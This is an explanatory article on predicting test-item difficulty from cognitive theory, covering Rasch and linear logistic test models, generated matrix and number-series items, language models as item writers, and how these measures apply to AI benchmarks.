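# Benchmarks Whose Items Have Theory-Predicted Difficulty for Humans and Machines

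## Test items, difficulty and the measures used to study them

A benchmark is a set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. In psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, each question is called an item. Test designers normally find out how hard an item is by giving it to many people or models and counting the correct answers. A smaller group of designers starts instead from a theory of how a solver reaches the answer, builds items from that theory, and calculates each item's difficulty before anyone has attempted it. Psychologists began using this approach in the 1980s for tests of human reasoning, and researchers now apply it to language models. If the calculations hold for these models, researchers might be able to predict where a model will fail.

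Consider two number series, each of which the test-taker must continue:

3, 6, 9, 12, 15, …

3, 4, 6, 9, 14, …

To continue the series 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, the solver only has to add 3, which gives 18. In the series 3, 4, 6, 9, 14, the steps keep changing, so the solver has to write out the differences (1, 2, 3, 5), notice that each difference from the third on is the sum of the two before it, and add the next difference, 8, to 14 to get 22. Most people would guess that the second series is harder, but it is less obvious how much harder it is, or how anyone could know without a trial.

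Sun, Liu and Luo (2019), in *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*, wrote a program that produces series of both kinds and gave 92 of them to 466 students. In their theory, difficulty depended on the number of arithmetic steps, the type of step, and whether the series used integers, fractions or square roots. Two-step items were much harder on average. A calculated difficulty applies only when students solve the item the way the theory assumes. For example, the program built 2, 5, 7, 12, 19 as a two-step item, but each term from the third on is also the sum of the two before it, so the researchers discarded the item because a student could solve it in one step.

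### Proportion correct and the Rasch model

The simplest measure of difficulty is the proportion of test-takers who answer correctly, but it depends on the group's ability as well as on the item. Frank Baker's 2001 textbook, *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, gives an example in which the proportion correct for the same item is .3 in a weak group and .8 in a strong one.

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that pull the two apart. They give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's parameters. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch introduced:

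P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and the probability of success depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, the probability is one half. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. In the data of Sun and colleagues, items built like 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 had an average difficulty of −3.46, and items built like 3, 4, 6, 9, 14 had an average of 1.53. A student of ability 0 would solve a typical easy item with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3.46)), or 0.97, and a typical hard one with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.53)), or 0.18. The zero point is a convention, since adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

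Two extensions of the Rasch model are common. A discrimination parameter multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, so that some items separate slightly weaker from slightly stronger test-takers more sharply than others. A guessing parameter sets a minimum probability of a correct answer, since someone who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted the Rasch model and both extensions to the answers of more than 100 language models.

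The Rasch model is attractive because an item's estimated difficulty should be the same whichever group takes it, a property Baker calls group invariance. In Baker's example, an item has difficulty 0, so test-takers of ability −0.85 solve it 30% of the time and test-takers of ability 1.39 solve it 80% of the time. An analyst who fits the curve to either group should recover the same difficulty, 0. This requires the item to measure the same trait in both groups and the test to suit both populations. The two groups' results also need a common scale. Sun and colleagues gave the harder sets to university students and the easier ones to students at a vocational school and an evening college, so they had to include shared "anchor" items in the sets. Without anchors, they could not have distinguished a strong group facing hard items from a weak group facing easy ones.

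### How difficulty depends on who took the test

Those conditions hold less reliably for AI models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that the parameters psychometric methods extract depend strongly on which systems an analyst includes, and that developers keep replacing those systems. The population of leading models turns over within months, much faster than a population of schoolchildren changes.

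Some evidence suggests the worry is exaggerated. *RIDE* (2025) describes a check in which researchers estimated the difficulty of 2,000 items from 35 models, then added up to five more models and found the order of difficulty almost unchanged. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied 1,000 openly downloadable models on the 14,042 items of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They split the models randomly into two halves, and the item difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.992.

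Random halves are an easy test, though. The 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of base family and size, so each half contains close relatives of the models in the other, and next year's models will not be a random draw from this year's. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test. They estimated item difficulties from thousands of models, sorted the items into ten bins, and then tested models from the Qwen3 family, which were not used in the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest, so the difficulty order held for new models at the level of these coarse bins.

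Benchmark rankings are less dependable for models with nearly equal scores. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that were easier for one family of models than for another of equal overall ability. They then rescored the models on the half of each benchmark's items where this difference was smallest. The overall rankings hardly changed, but many close pairs did swap places. Among models from different families that had started within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% of pairs swapped on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when the researchers chose the same number of items at random. On the fifth benchmark, the rate was no higher than with random items.

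Small samples are another problem. A large exam can draw on huge numbers of students, but an evaluator may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from so few can be much less precise. Having few models also makes it harder to connect the old scale to the new one when a benchmark is updated. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines two versions of METR's Time Horizon, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Seven systems had results on both versions, but the paper estimates that detecting a 10% departure between the scales would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

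### Three things called difficulty

Papers in this area use "difficulty" for three quantities. Empirical difficulty is estimated from answers, separately for people and for models. Predicted difficulty is calculated from an item's features before any person or model answers it.

Different measures of difficulty can disagree. Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and text length, and found mostly weak correlations. They call these measures human-based, but none of them records whether people answered the item correctly. The measures are closer to informal predictions of difficulty, so the weak correlations don't show whether models and people struggle with the same items.

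Putting people and models on one scale also requires the items to measure the same thing in both groups, an assumption psychometricians call measurement invariance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) treats this as a precondition for any comparison between the two, and illustrates its failure with a personality test. A person may need to reason through an item that a model can simply recall from its training data. The same value on the scale would then represent different abilities.

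Predicted difficulty still depends partly on particular people or machines. The linear logistic test model, the usual tool for tests of people, gives each feature of an item a weight and adds the weights to predict difficulty. Those weights come from earlier test-takers' answers. Another approach avoids this by deriving difficulty from the solution alone. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) calculates difficulty from the length of the description the hidden rule needs and the amount of computation it takes to run. The result still depends on a reference machine, in this case a particular language model.

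### What prediction makes possible

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark no longer reliably separates the leading models. Evaluators then write new items, but these also leak into training data, as Hernández-Orallo observes. Because of this leakage, called contamination, a model can answer from memory if it has seen an item or something close to it, and its score then overstates its ability. Field-testing every replacement is slow and expensive, as *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) points out for educational tests. A generator with a working theory of difficulty can produce a new series, with new numbers and a known difficulty, just before the test.

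Generating new items protects individual items better than it protects the test. Sun and colleagues note that people who practise enough can learn the templates behind generated items. A developer could also use the generator to produce training data. Changing the numbers would not protect the test from a model that had learned all 18 patterns in Sun and colleagues' program.

Theory can also predict the difficulty of items that nobody has solved. In a plain Rasch analysis, an item that every test-taker fails has no finite difficulty estimate, because a higher estimate always fits the data better. The analysis therefore cannot distinguish an unsolved item that is slightly too hard from one that is far too hard. The same problem occurs with very easy items, and Sun and colleagues discarded six that more than 95% of students got right. A designer who generates a series from a hidden rule knows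 the answer without solving the item and can calculate its difficulty from the rule. That prediction remains untested until some system begins to solve such items.

Linking items to the mental operations they require can also help explain why a test-taker failed. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tied each type of series to the operations it should require. The series 1, 2, 4, 7 requires the solver to see that the steps grow. The series 2, 15, 4, 17, 7, 19, 11, 21, 16 requires this too, but the solver must first notice that it interleaves two series. Someone who solves the first item but fails the second probably didn't notice the two series, which a single difficulty estimate would not show.

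Zhou and colleagues reason in the same way about AI systems, using demand levels, which rate how much of each ability an item requires. In their illustration, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the item demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, use a cruder yes-or-no version. Their table lists which of 28 skills each of 903 mathematics problems needs, and a model that lacks even one required skill should fail unless it guesses correctly. Such explanations depend on the theory behind them. It would have been wrong, for example, to explain a student's success on 2, 5, 7, 12, 19 by a command of two-step rules.

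### Measuring how good a prediction is

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a theory predicts difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four items, and the observed difficulties are 1, 3, 2 and 4. The correlation is 0.8. Its square, 0.64, is the variance explained, which means the predictions account for 64% of the variation in observed difficulty.

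Sun and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the difficulties calculated from features and those from the Rasch model, or 77% of variance explained. Paquin and Jain used nine features of the question text, such as sentence structure and word rarity, and explained 3.57% of the variance on MMLU, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. Part of the gap comes from the materials, since a generator holds nearly everything constant except the features in its theory, while MMLU combines 57 subjects. The 77% also measures fit to existing data, because the feature weights were estimated from the same students' answers. Correlation also ignores constant shifts. If every item were two units harder than predicted, the correlation would still be 0.88, but students would fail far more often than expected.

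Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to evaluate predictions about single answers. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Suppose a predictor gave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three items that a model went on to solve, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it failed. Of the six pairs of a success and a failure, all but one (0.4 and 0.6) are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A high AUROC is easy to get on a test that mixes trivial items with impossible ones.

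Halving all five of those probabilities leaves the AUROC at 0.83, although the predictions are now far too low. Calibration error measures this mismatch. To compute it, an analyst groups items by their stated probability of success, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of items in the group. Good calibration does not imply good ranking either, since someone who forecasts the model's overall success rate for every item has no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5.

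A small average calibration error can also hide a larger error on the items a person uses. Suppose a predictor gives 100 items a 0.9 chance of success and the model solves 80 of them, and gives another 100 items a 0.5 chance and the model solves 50. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.05. But a person who used the model only on the items marked 0.9 would see it fail one time in five instead of the predicted one in ten.

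## Generating items from a theory of how people solve them

Asking experts is the easiest way to predict an item's difficulty, but their predictions are unreliable. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, review studies that compared experts' predictions with the difficulties later estimated from answers. The correlations ranged from 0.10 or less to 0.80. Experts improved when they learned how difficult earlier items had turned out to be and which features make which mental steps harder, but they still had trouble with items beyond their own ability.

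Generating items from a theory makes predictions of their difficulty less dependent on anyone's judgement. The designer first works out how people solve the task and which visible features of an item should make each mental step harder. The designer then chooses which features to vary, writes a program that produces items with those features, and checks that each item has exactly one defensible answer. Finally, the designer calculates each item's predicted difficulty and tests the predictions by giving the items to people. The psychologist Susan Embretson calls her version of this procedure the cognitive design system. One of its most extensive applications is the Abstract Reasoning Test, a set of matrix problems.

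### How people solve matrix problems

A matrix problem shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from a list of options. The best-known collection is Raven's Progressive Matrices. John Raven ranked his problem types by intuition and clinical experience. Later editions ordered the problems by how many people got them wrong, so their difficulty was well measured long before anyone could explain it.

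In *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) studied how college students solve Raven's problems by recording what the students said as they worked, where they looked, and which errors they made. All the students found one regularity at a time, going back to the grid for the next. The better students could find more abstract relations and keep track of more goals at once in working memory. To test whether this account was sufficient, Carpenter and colleagues wrote two programs. FAIRAVEN performs like the median student in their sample. BETTERAVEN, which finds more abstract relations and manages more goals, performs like one of the best students.

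They also found that five types of rule cover almost all of Raven's advanced problems. In the simplest, a feature stays constant along a row. In others, a feature such as size or number increases step by step, or the figures in two columns add up to the figure in the third. In a "distribution of three values", three values, such as a diamond, a triangle and a square, each appear once in a row. A distribution of three takes solvers extra work because they try the simpler rules first and have to remember that these failed.

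### Building the Abstract Reasoning Test

In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, Embretson turned this account into scorable features. She took two from Carpenter and colleagues: the number of rules and whether the relations are abstract, for example because some cells lack an element that others have. Their account left out how people perceive the figures, so she added three display features: whether objects lie on top of one another (overlay), merge into one (fusion) or change shape (distortion). She also tried replacing the two rule features with a single measure of memory load, which sums the levels of an item's rules, with rules tried later counting for more.

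On Raven's existing items, the version with two rule features explained 79% of the variance in difficulty, and the version with memory load explained 81%. The display features contributed much less than the rules. However, Raven's items with more rules also tend to display their objects differently, so it is hard to tell which feature makes an item difficult. A designer who generates new items can separate the features by combining every kind of display with every number of rules.

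Embretson built 150 items from 30 structures, each of which fixes the rules and the display but leaves the particular objects open. She made five items from each structure, using different objects in each item. She kept the relation between the right and wrong options as similar as possible across items, and randomized the position of the right answer.

Her chapter illustrates the test with an item that works like this one (the shapes and shades here are arbitrary):

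| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| thin pale X in a circle | medium pale X in a square | thick pale X in a triangle |
| thin grey X in a square | medium grey X in a triangle | thick grey X in a circle |
| thin black X in a triangle | medium black X in a circle | ? |

The X gets thicker along each row, so the missing X is thick. It gets darker down each column, so the missing X is black. The outer shape neither stays the same nor changes in steady steps, so the solver has to abandon those two rules and notice that each shape appears once in every row and column, which leaves the square. The answer is a thick black X in a square.

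This item has three rules and no abstract relations. In Embretson's later analysis of 90 of the items, difficulty started at −2.14 and rose by about 0.72 with each rule. An item with three rules and no fused or distorted figures therefore has a predicted difficulty very close to 0, and a test-taker of ability 0 should solve it half the time. Removing the outer shapes would leave two rules and lower the prediction to −0.71. Making the relations abstract instead would raise the prediction by 0.78.

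### Radicals and incidentals

The number of rules is a radical, a feature that should change difficulty according to the theory. The choice of an X rather than an arrow is an incidental, a feature that should not affect difficulty. Items that differ only in incidentals are called isomorphs or clones and should be equally hard. Items that differ in a radical are called variants.

The distinction is a hypothesis about solvers, and the designer can get it wrong in either direction. Evidence also supports Sun and colleagues' warning that people can learn the templates behind generated items. According to Sommer and Arendasy, people who retake a test gain on average about 0.4 standard deviations with identical items and a little over 0.2 with an alternate form. But when the alternate items differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical ones.

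### How well the predictions fitted

In a first trial of the new items, the two versions of the theory predicted difficulty nearly as well as they had for Raven's items. Embretson's analysis of the 90 items, three from each structure, is more informative because it compared the theory with models that made fewer assumptions. The least restrictive model gave each item its own difficulty and discrimination. A second gave the three items from each structure the same difficulty and discrimination. The most restrictive calculated both values from the five features.

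The structure model fit very well, achieving about 88% of the freest model's improvement over treating all items alike. Embretson's index of fit, whose square gives this share, was 0.94. Changing the objects therefore made little difference, as it should if they are incidentals. The feature model's index, measured against the structure model, was only 0.74, so the features captured about 55% of the improvement that came from knowing the structure. Embretson concludes that the cognitive model does not fully reflect the differences between structures. The sample problem that Carpenter and colleagues use suggests one reason. It has three rules, two of them distributions of three values, yet it corresponds to one of the easiest problems in Raven's test.

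Fusion and distortion were expected to make items harder, but both received negative weights, so items with these features were easier than the rest of the formula implied. The display features did not vary within structures in these data, so their separate effects are hard to trust. In a later experiment, Diehl and Embretson combined eight structures with eight kinds of display. Display affected difficulty, but much less than the rules did.

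Display had a clearer effect on discrimination. Items with fused, distorted or overlaid figures separated stronger from weaker test-takers less sharply, probably because they partly measured eyesight or patience. Embretson points out that a designer who wants a purer test of reasoning could leave out fusion and distortion.

### Generating items from templates

Most generated tests begin with much less theory than this. Gierl and Lai's *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (2013) describes a three-step method. A specialist marks the parts of a good existing item that can change, then lists the permitted content for each part, and a program combines them. Their example is a medical licensing question about hernias. The patient's age and sex, the pain, its location and how suddenly it began, the physical findings, and the white blood cell count can all change. The program must exclude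 combinations that make no medical sense and choose answer options to suit each patient.

One such template can produce hundreds or thousands of items, which saves a lot of money. Gierl and Lai cite estimates that an item written by a specialist costs $1,500 to $2,500 and that a 40-question adaptive test given twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 items. At those rates, a 2,000-item bank would cost $3 million to $5 million.

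A template gives weaker grounds for predicting difficulty. If trial data show how hard the original item is, and the program changes only true incidentals, the new items should be about as hard. Embretson reports that this worked for mathematics items from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Items from the same template were very similar in difficulty, and scores on the generated items correlated with official GRE scores as strongly as two official sittings correlate with each other. But Sommer and Arendasy note that difficulty sometimes varies considerably within a template. Gierl and Lai say that items need a field test when a specialist changes the parts more freely to get variety.

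A strong theory can also predict the difficulty of an untried combination of features, which a template cannot do. But in Embretson's data, shared structure predicted items' difficulty more accurately than their features did.

### Language models as item writers

These methods are easiest to apply to shapes and numbers. A program can swap a circle for a square without any information about either shape, but swapping one word for another can change a sentence's meaning. Language models can write sensible sentences, so test developers have begun using them to write verbal items.

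*Automated Generation of Verbal Analogical Reasoning Items*, a conference paper from April 2026, combines a language model with cognitive design. The researchers first model how people solve verbal analogies and identify the features that affect each stage. They then use OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn those features into templates, and produce and evaluate items in bulk. The theory determines what should make an item hard, and GPT-4o supplies the wording. The abstract calls the application successful but reports no predicted or observed item difficulties.

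Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues report detailed results for a much simpler arrangement in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*. In a field test for the IEA, the organisation behind the international school test TIMSS, they used GPT-4o to generate mathematics and science items for Polish fourth-graders. The prompts specified the topic and the kind of thinking required, and usually included example items from TIMSS. The researchers removed duplicates and plainly incorrect items but changed almost none of the remaining wording. In autumn 2024 they mixed 96 of the generated items with 96 real TIMSS items and analysed the answers of 1,200 pupils.

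The generated items measured much the same abilities as the real TIMSS items, with correlations between the two sets of 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. Their main problem was difficulty. Muszyński and colleagues counted an item as too easy if its difficulty was below −2 and too hard if it was above 2. Of the 96 generated items, 32 fell outside this range, compared with 5 of the 95 TIMSS items they could analyse. The generated mathematics items tended to be too easy and the science items too hard, including one that no pupil solved. Four generated items, but no TIMSS items, had negative discrimination, meaning that more able pupils were less likely to solve them.

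For a third of the generated items, the researchers told GPT-4o to make the item challenging, or "a bit" challenging if it was a mathematics item. This did not reliably make the items harder. The mathematics items from this prompt included more hard items than the other sets did, but also more very easy ones.

The researchers took another third of the items from an earlier pilot, choosing them because experts had rated them well. In science, only 3 of these 16 items fell outside the difficulty limits, compared with 8 and 7 in the other two sets, and Muszyński and colleagues take this as evidence that experts can judge difficulty. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the science items that were too hard asked pupils to write an answer, and the experts' set had only two such items, while the other sets had seven each. In mathematics, the experts' set did worst, with 6 of 16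 items outside the limits.

The comparison puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because TIMSS items have survived years of trials and editing. It also tests a language model working without a theory of difficulty, since the prompts did not specify the features that make an item hard.

Language models look better at writing items in studies where people did more of the selection or the task was narrower. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* compares 24 pairs of medical exam questions, each with one question written by a person and one by GPT-4o under human supervision. On average, students answered 65% of the human-written questions and 67% of the generated ones correctly. In *Using OpenAI GPT to Generate Reading Comprehension Items*, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences for items that ask the reader to find the sentence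 that doesn't belong. The item design followed a model of how readers draw inferences, and the items were similar in difficulty to one another when 1,607 eighth-graders took them.

Without such constraints, difficulty can shift in either direction. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* reports that when ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of existing emotional intelligence tests, one was easier than its original and another was harder.

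Newer models write more convincing exam items. In *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, a study of dental exam questions, experienced academics could not tell items written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from those written by their colleagues. This is good evidence that the model can match the style of expert items, but an item written in that style can still be far too easy.

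*A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation (2026)* goes further towards controlling difficulty. Several language-model agents write reading items to a specification that includes how complex the reasoning should be. Experts then compared pairs of items and explained which seemed harder. About 58% of their reasons concerned reasoning or matching the options to the passage, which is close to what the researchers meant to vary. However, experts' impressions of difficulty have a poor record, which is a reason to wait for readers' answers.

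### Where generation breaks down

Some generated multiple-choice items do not have exactly one correct option. In the IEA pilot, reviewers found an addition item that listed the correct sum, 579, twice, and a shopping item whose answer, 8 zlotys, was not among the options. Another item asked which process is essential for plant survival and offered photosynthesis, respiration, transpiration and pollination. A pupil could defend any of the four.

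Programs that generate items by exact rules can also produce questions with no single answer. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models (2026)* describes a benchmark for AI models that includes algebra puzzles with more unknowns than equations. Suppose that a + b = 7 and a + b + c = 10. Then c must be 3, but a could take many values, so a generator using these equations may ask for c but not for a.

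An item with one answer can also have several routes to it. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a row of arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock. A solver can see three values that each appear once, or an arrow that turns 120 degrees at each step. The second reading uses a simpler type of rule, so a designer who had the first in mind may overestimate the item's difficulty. The number series 2, 5, 7, 12, 19 also had more than one route to its answer.

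Answer options can also create a shortcut. Suppose the correct answer to the matrix item above is a thick black X in a square, and each wrong option breaks one rule: a medium black X in a square, a thick grey X in a square, and a thick black X in a circle. "Thick", "black" and "square" each appear in three of the four options, so a test-taker can find the answer by choosing the most common features, without looking at the grid. Offering all eight combinations of thick or medium, black or grey, and square or circle removes this clue, because every feature then appears four times.

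An item can also be easier when its wrong options leave out a common mistake. The options for 7 × (3 + 2) in the pilot were 21, 25, 35 and 50. One expert said that pupils who ignore the bracket would get 23. Since 23 is not an option, those pupils learn that they have made a mistake and can try again.

Some surface changes also affect difficulty. The experts who compared reading items sometimes mentioned figurative language, tone and the length of the options, none of which the researchers had tried to control. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* predicts that true incidentals will be much harder to create in meaningful text than in abstract figures, even with language models, because changing the wording tends to change a radical too.

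An item's topic can also affect groups of test-takers differently. In the IEA field test, four science items were harder for one sex than for the other among students of equal ability. The three that favoured boys were all about electrical conductivity. Two of the four were real TIMSS items, so careful human writing had not prevented the problem.

The medium in which an item is presented may also affect its difficulty. The algebra puzzles in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* come in two versions with the same underlying mathematics, one with pictures of balanced scales and one that describes the scales in words. A difficulty calculated from the equations alone would be the same for both versions, and would be wrong for at least one of them if extracting the quantities from either the pictures or the text is a real obstacle.

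## Predicting difficulty from item features

Embretson calculated the difficulty of a matrix item by starting from a constant and adding a fixed amount for each rule. This way of calculating comes from the linear logistic test model (LLTM), which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published in 1973. Fischer began from the idea that an item is as hard as the mental operations it requires. The model multiplies each feature of an item by a weight and adds up the results:

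difficulty of item i = constant + (feature 1 × weight 1) + (feature 2 × weight 2) + …

The total then takes the place of the item's difficulty in the Rasch model.

Consider an invented test of number series whose items differ in the number of rules beyond the first and in whether they have a non-adjacent dependency. A non-adjacent dependency means that a term depends on a term earlier than the one just before it. Suppose the constant is −2.0, each extra rule adds 0.9, and a non-adjacent dependency adds 0.6.

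| Series | Extra rules | Non-adjacent dependencies | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, … | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 4, 5, 7, 10, 14, … | 1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 3, 5, 6, 10, 12, 20, 24, … | 0 | 1 | −1.4 |
| 2, 5, 5, 12, 13, 28, 31, … | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the third series, each term is double the term two places back. The last series also doubles the term two places back, but then adds a number (first extra rule) that grows by 1 each time (second extra rule). So 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, 2 × 5 + 2 is 12, and the next term is 2 × 28 + 6, or 62. The difficulty of this series is −2.0 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.4. A person of ability 1 solves it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.65, and solves the first series with probability 0.95.

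### Estimating the weights

Psychometricians call the table of items by features a Q-matrix. *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* (Baghaei and Hohensinn, 2017) treats this table as the theory under test, because it lists the operations each item requires. The analyst fills in the table from the theory, gives the items to a group of people, and finds the constant and weights that make their answers most probable. If two items differ only by one extra rule, the gap between their difficulties estimates that rule's weight. The fitting procedure uses all such comparisons at once.

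The linear logistic test model (LLTM) can explain item difficulties only if it uses few weights. In a test of 24 items, the Rasch model estimates 23 separate difficulties once the analyst has fixed the zero point. An LLTM with 23 weights could reproduce any set of difficulties, so it would be equivalent to the Rasch model. *Equivalent linear logistic test models* (2000) therefore requires fewer weights than the number of items minus one.

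In *Descriptive and explanatory item response models* (2004), Wilson and De Boeck call the Rasch model descriptive, because it estimates each item's difficulty without explaining it, and the LLTM explanatory. Personal characteristics such as age or schooling can explain ability in the same way. Their example is a 24-item questionnaire on verbal aggression, given to 316 psychology students. Each item describes a frustrating situation and a response, and its difficulty is how reluctant people are to say yes. For the item about wanting to scold someone when a bus fails to stop, the LLTM starts with a constant of 0.31, subtracts 1.03 because someone else is to blame, and adds 0.02 because the response is scolding. The predicted difficulty is therefore −0.70, compared with a Rasch estimate of −0.57.

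*The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) proposes extending these models by replacing the hand-made list of features with a structured map of the ability the test measures. An item's place on the map would determine its difficulty.

### Why the plain model is usually rejected

The prediction for the bus item was off by only 0.13, but the plain LLTM allows for no error. It implies that items with the same features are exactly equally hard. The usual check is a likelihood-ratio test of whether the Rasch model, which gives each item its own difficulty, fits the answers better than the LLTM by more than chance would explain. As more people answer the items, the chance variation in each item's results shrinks, but a real gap of 0.13 stays the same size. With enough people, the likelihood-ratio test will detect the gap and reject the LLTM.

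For the aggression questionnaire, the test decisively rejected the LLTM, although the difficulties it predicted correlated at 0.94 with the Rasch difficulties. *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task* also reports a correlation of 0.94 despite a test statistic of 54.2, far above the rejection threshold of 11.1. Rejection is so common that researchers can infer very little from it about whether the theory is any good.

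### Adding an error term

The obvious repair is to add an error term, as in ordinary regression. Janssen, Schepers and Peres (2004), in *Models with item and item group predictors*, describe this version of the LLTM:

difficulty of item i = constant + sum of (feature × weight) + residual for item i

The residuals follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and the analyst estimates their spread from the data. Suppose their standard deviation in the number series test is 0.5. The last series in the table still has a predicted difficulty of 0.4, but 95% of items with its features will have true difficulties between −0.58 and 1.38. Across that range, the chance that a person of ability 1 solves the item falls from about 0.83 to about 0.41. Averaged over many such items, the person's success rate would be about 0.64, almost the same as the plain model's 0.65, so the residual matters mainly for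 predictions about single items.

*Random Item IRT Models* (De Boeck, 2008) applied this version to the aggression questionnaire. The features explained 87.5% of the variance in item difficulty, leaving a residual variance of 0.16 out of 1.28. The weights hardly changed, but they became much less certain. The weight for doing something aggressive rather than only wanting to went from 0.68 (standard error 0.06) to 0.71 (standard error 0.15).

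The larger standard error better reflects the uncertainty in an estimated weight, which depends on which items the designer wrote as well as on who answered them. Recruiting more people reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the test-takers, so a study with thousands of test-takers and 20 items can still estimate the weights imprecisely. In the number series study by Loe and colleagues, all five mental operations had statistically significant weights in the plain model. When the researchers added the error term, the weight for noticing a single coherent series was no longer significant.

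Residual variance may also differ between kinds of item. De Boeck suspected that many things besides the listed features affect what people would actually do. He estimated a residual variance of 0.21 for "doing" items and 0.04 for "wanting" items, but with 12 items of each kind, the estimates were too imprecise to confirm a difference.

If the size of a prediction's error is known, the prediction can be combined with the results of a small trial. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) describes using item features this way to reduce the number of people needed for pretesting. Suppose that the features predict a difficulty of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a small trial gives an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5. The two are equally precise, so the best combined estimate is halfway between them, at 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.35. The trial alone would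 have needed twice as many people to reach that precision.

### Families of generated items

Items from the same template, called siblings, share more than their listed features, and a model can account for this. Embretson's analysis included both extremes, a separate difficulty for each item and a single difficulty for all siblings in a family. The related siblings model falls between these. It assumes that item difficulties vary around a family mean, and the analyst estimates both the mean and the amount of variation. The analyst can then put a new sibling straight into a test, with a predicted difficulty and a margin of error.

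*Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011) combines the related siblings model with the LLTM. The radicals determine the family mean, and the incidentals produce the scatter around it. The researchers applied the model to 33 figure analogies in 11 families, taken by 1,350 children aged 6 to 14. Each item shows one figure changing into another, and the child applies the same change to a third. The researchers asked whether the number of changes and the number of elements in the figure were enough to explain the differences between families.

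Four of the families had the same values on both features, so the model assigned all four a mean difficulty of −1.43, but their freely estimated means ranged from −2.12 to −0.91. The two-feature model still explained 78% of the variance in item difficulty, compared with 91% for the model with free family means. Embretson's matrix problems showed a similar gap between prediction from features and prediction from structures.

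Geerlings and colleagues also used simulations to study how best to collect data for such a model. Each of 500 simulated test-takers answered one item from each family. With 8 families of 10 items, the average error in a family's estimated difficulty was 0.114. Doubling the number of items per family reduced it only to 0.103, while doubling the number of families reduced it to 0.065. Part of that gain came from the longer test. But each item also helps estimate the weight of every radical it contains, which improves the predictions for other families.

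### Interactions between features

The LLTM assumes that an extra rule adds the same amount of difficulty to every item. This may be wrong if, for example, the solver has to hold several rules in mind while also looking two places back. Wilson and De Boeck handle such interactions by multiplying the two features and adding the product to the model as another feature with its own weight.

Suppose the number of extra rules times the number of non-adjacent dependencies has a weight of 0.5. The last series in the table has two extra rules and one dependency, so its product is 2 and its difficulty rises by 1.0, to 1.4. The chance that a person of ability 1 solves it falls from 0.65 to 0.40. The other three series have a product of 0, so their predictions stay the same. A designer who had tried out only items like those three could not have discovered the interaction and would have overestimated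 how many people could solve the last series.

Geerlings and colleagues list omitted interactions between features as one possible reason why a model predicts the wrong difficulty for whole families of items. But including every interaction is impractical, since ten features form 45 pairs and each pair needs items that combine the two features. Researchers therefore have to use theory to choose which interactions to include.

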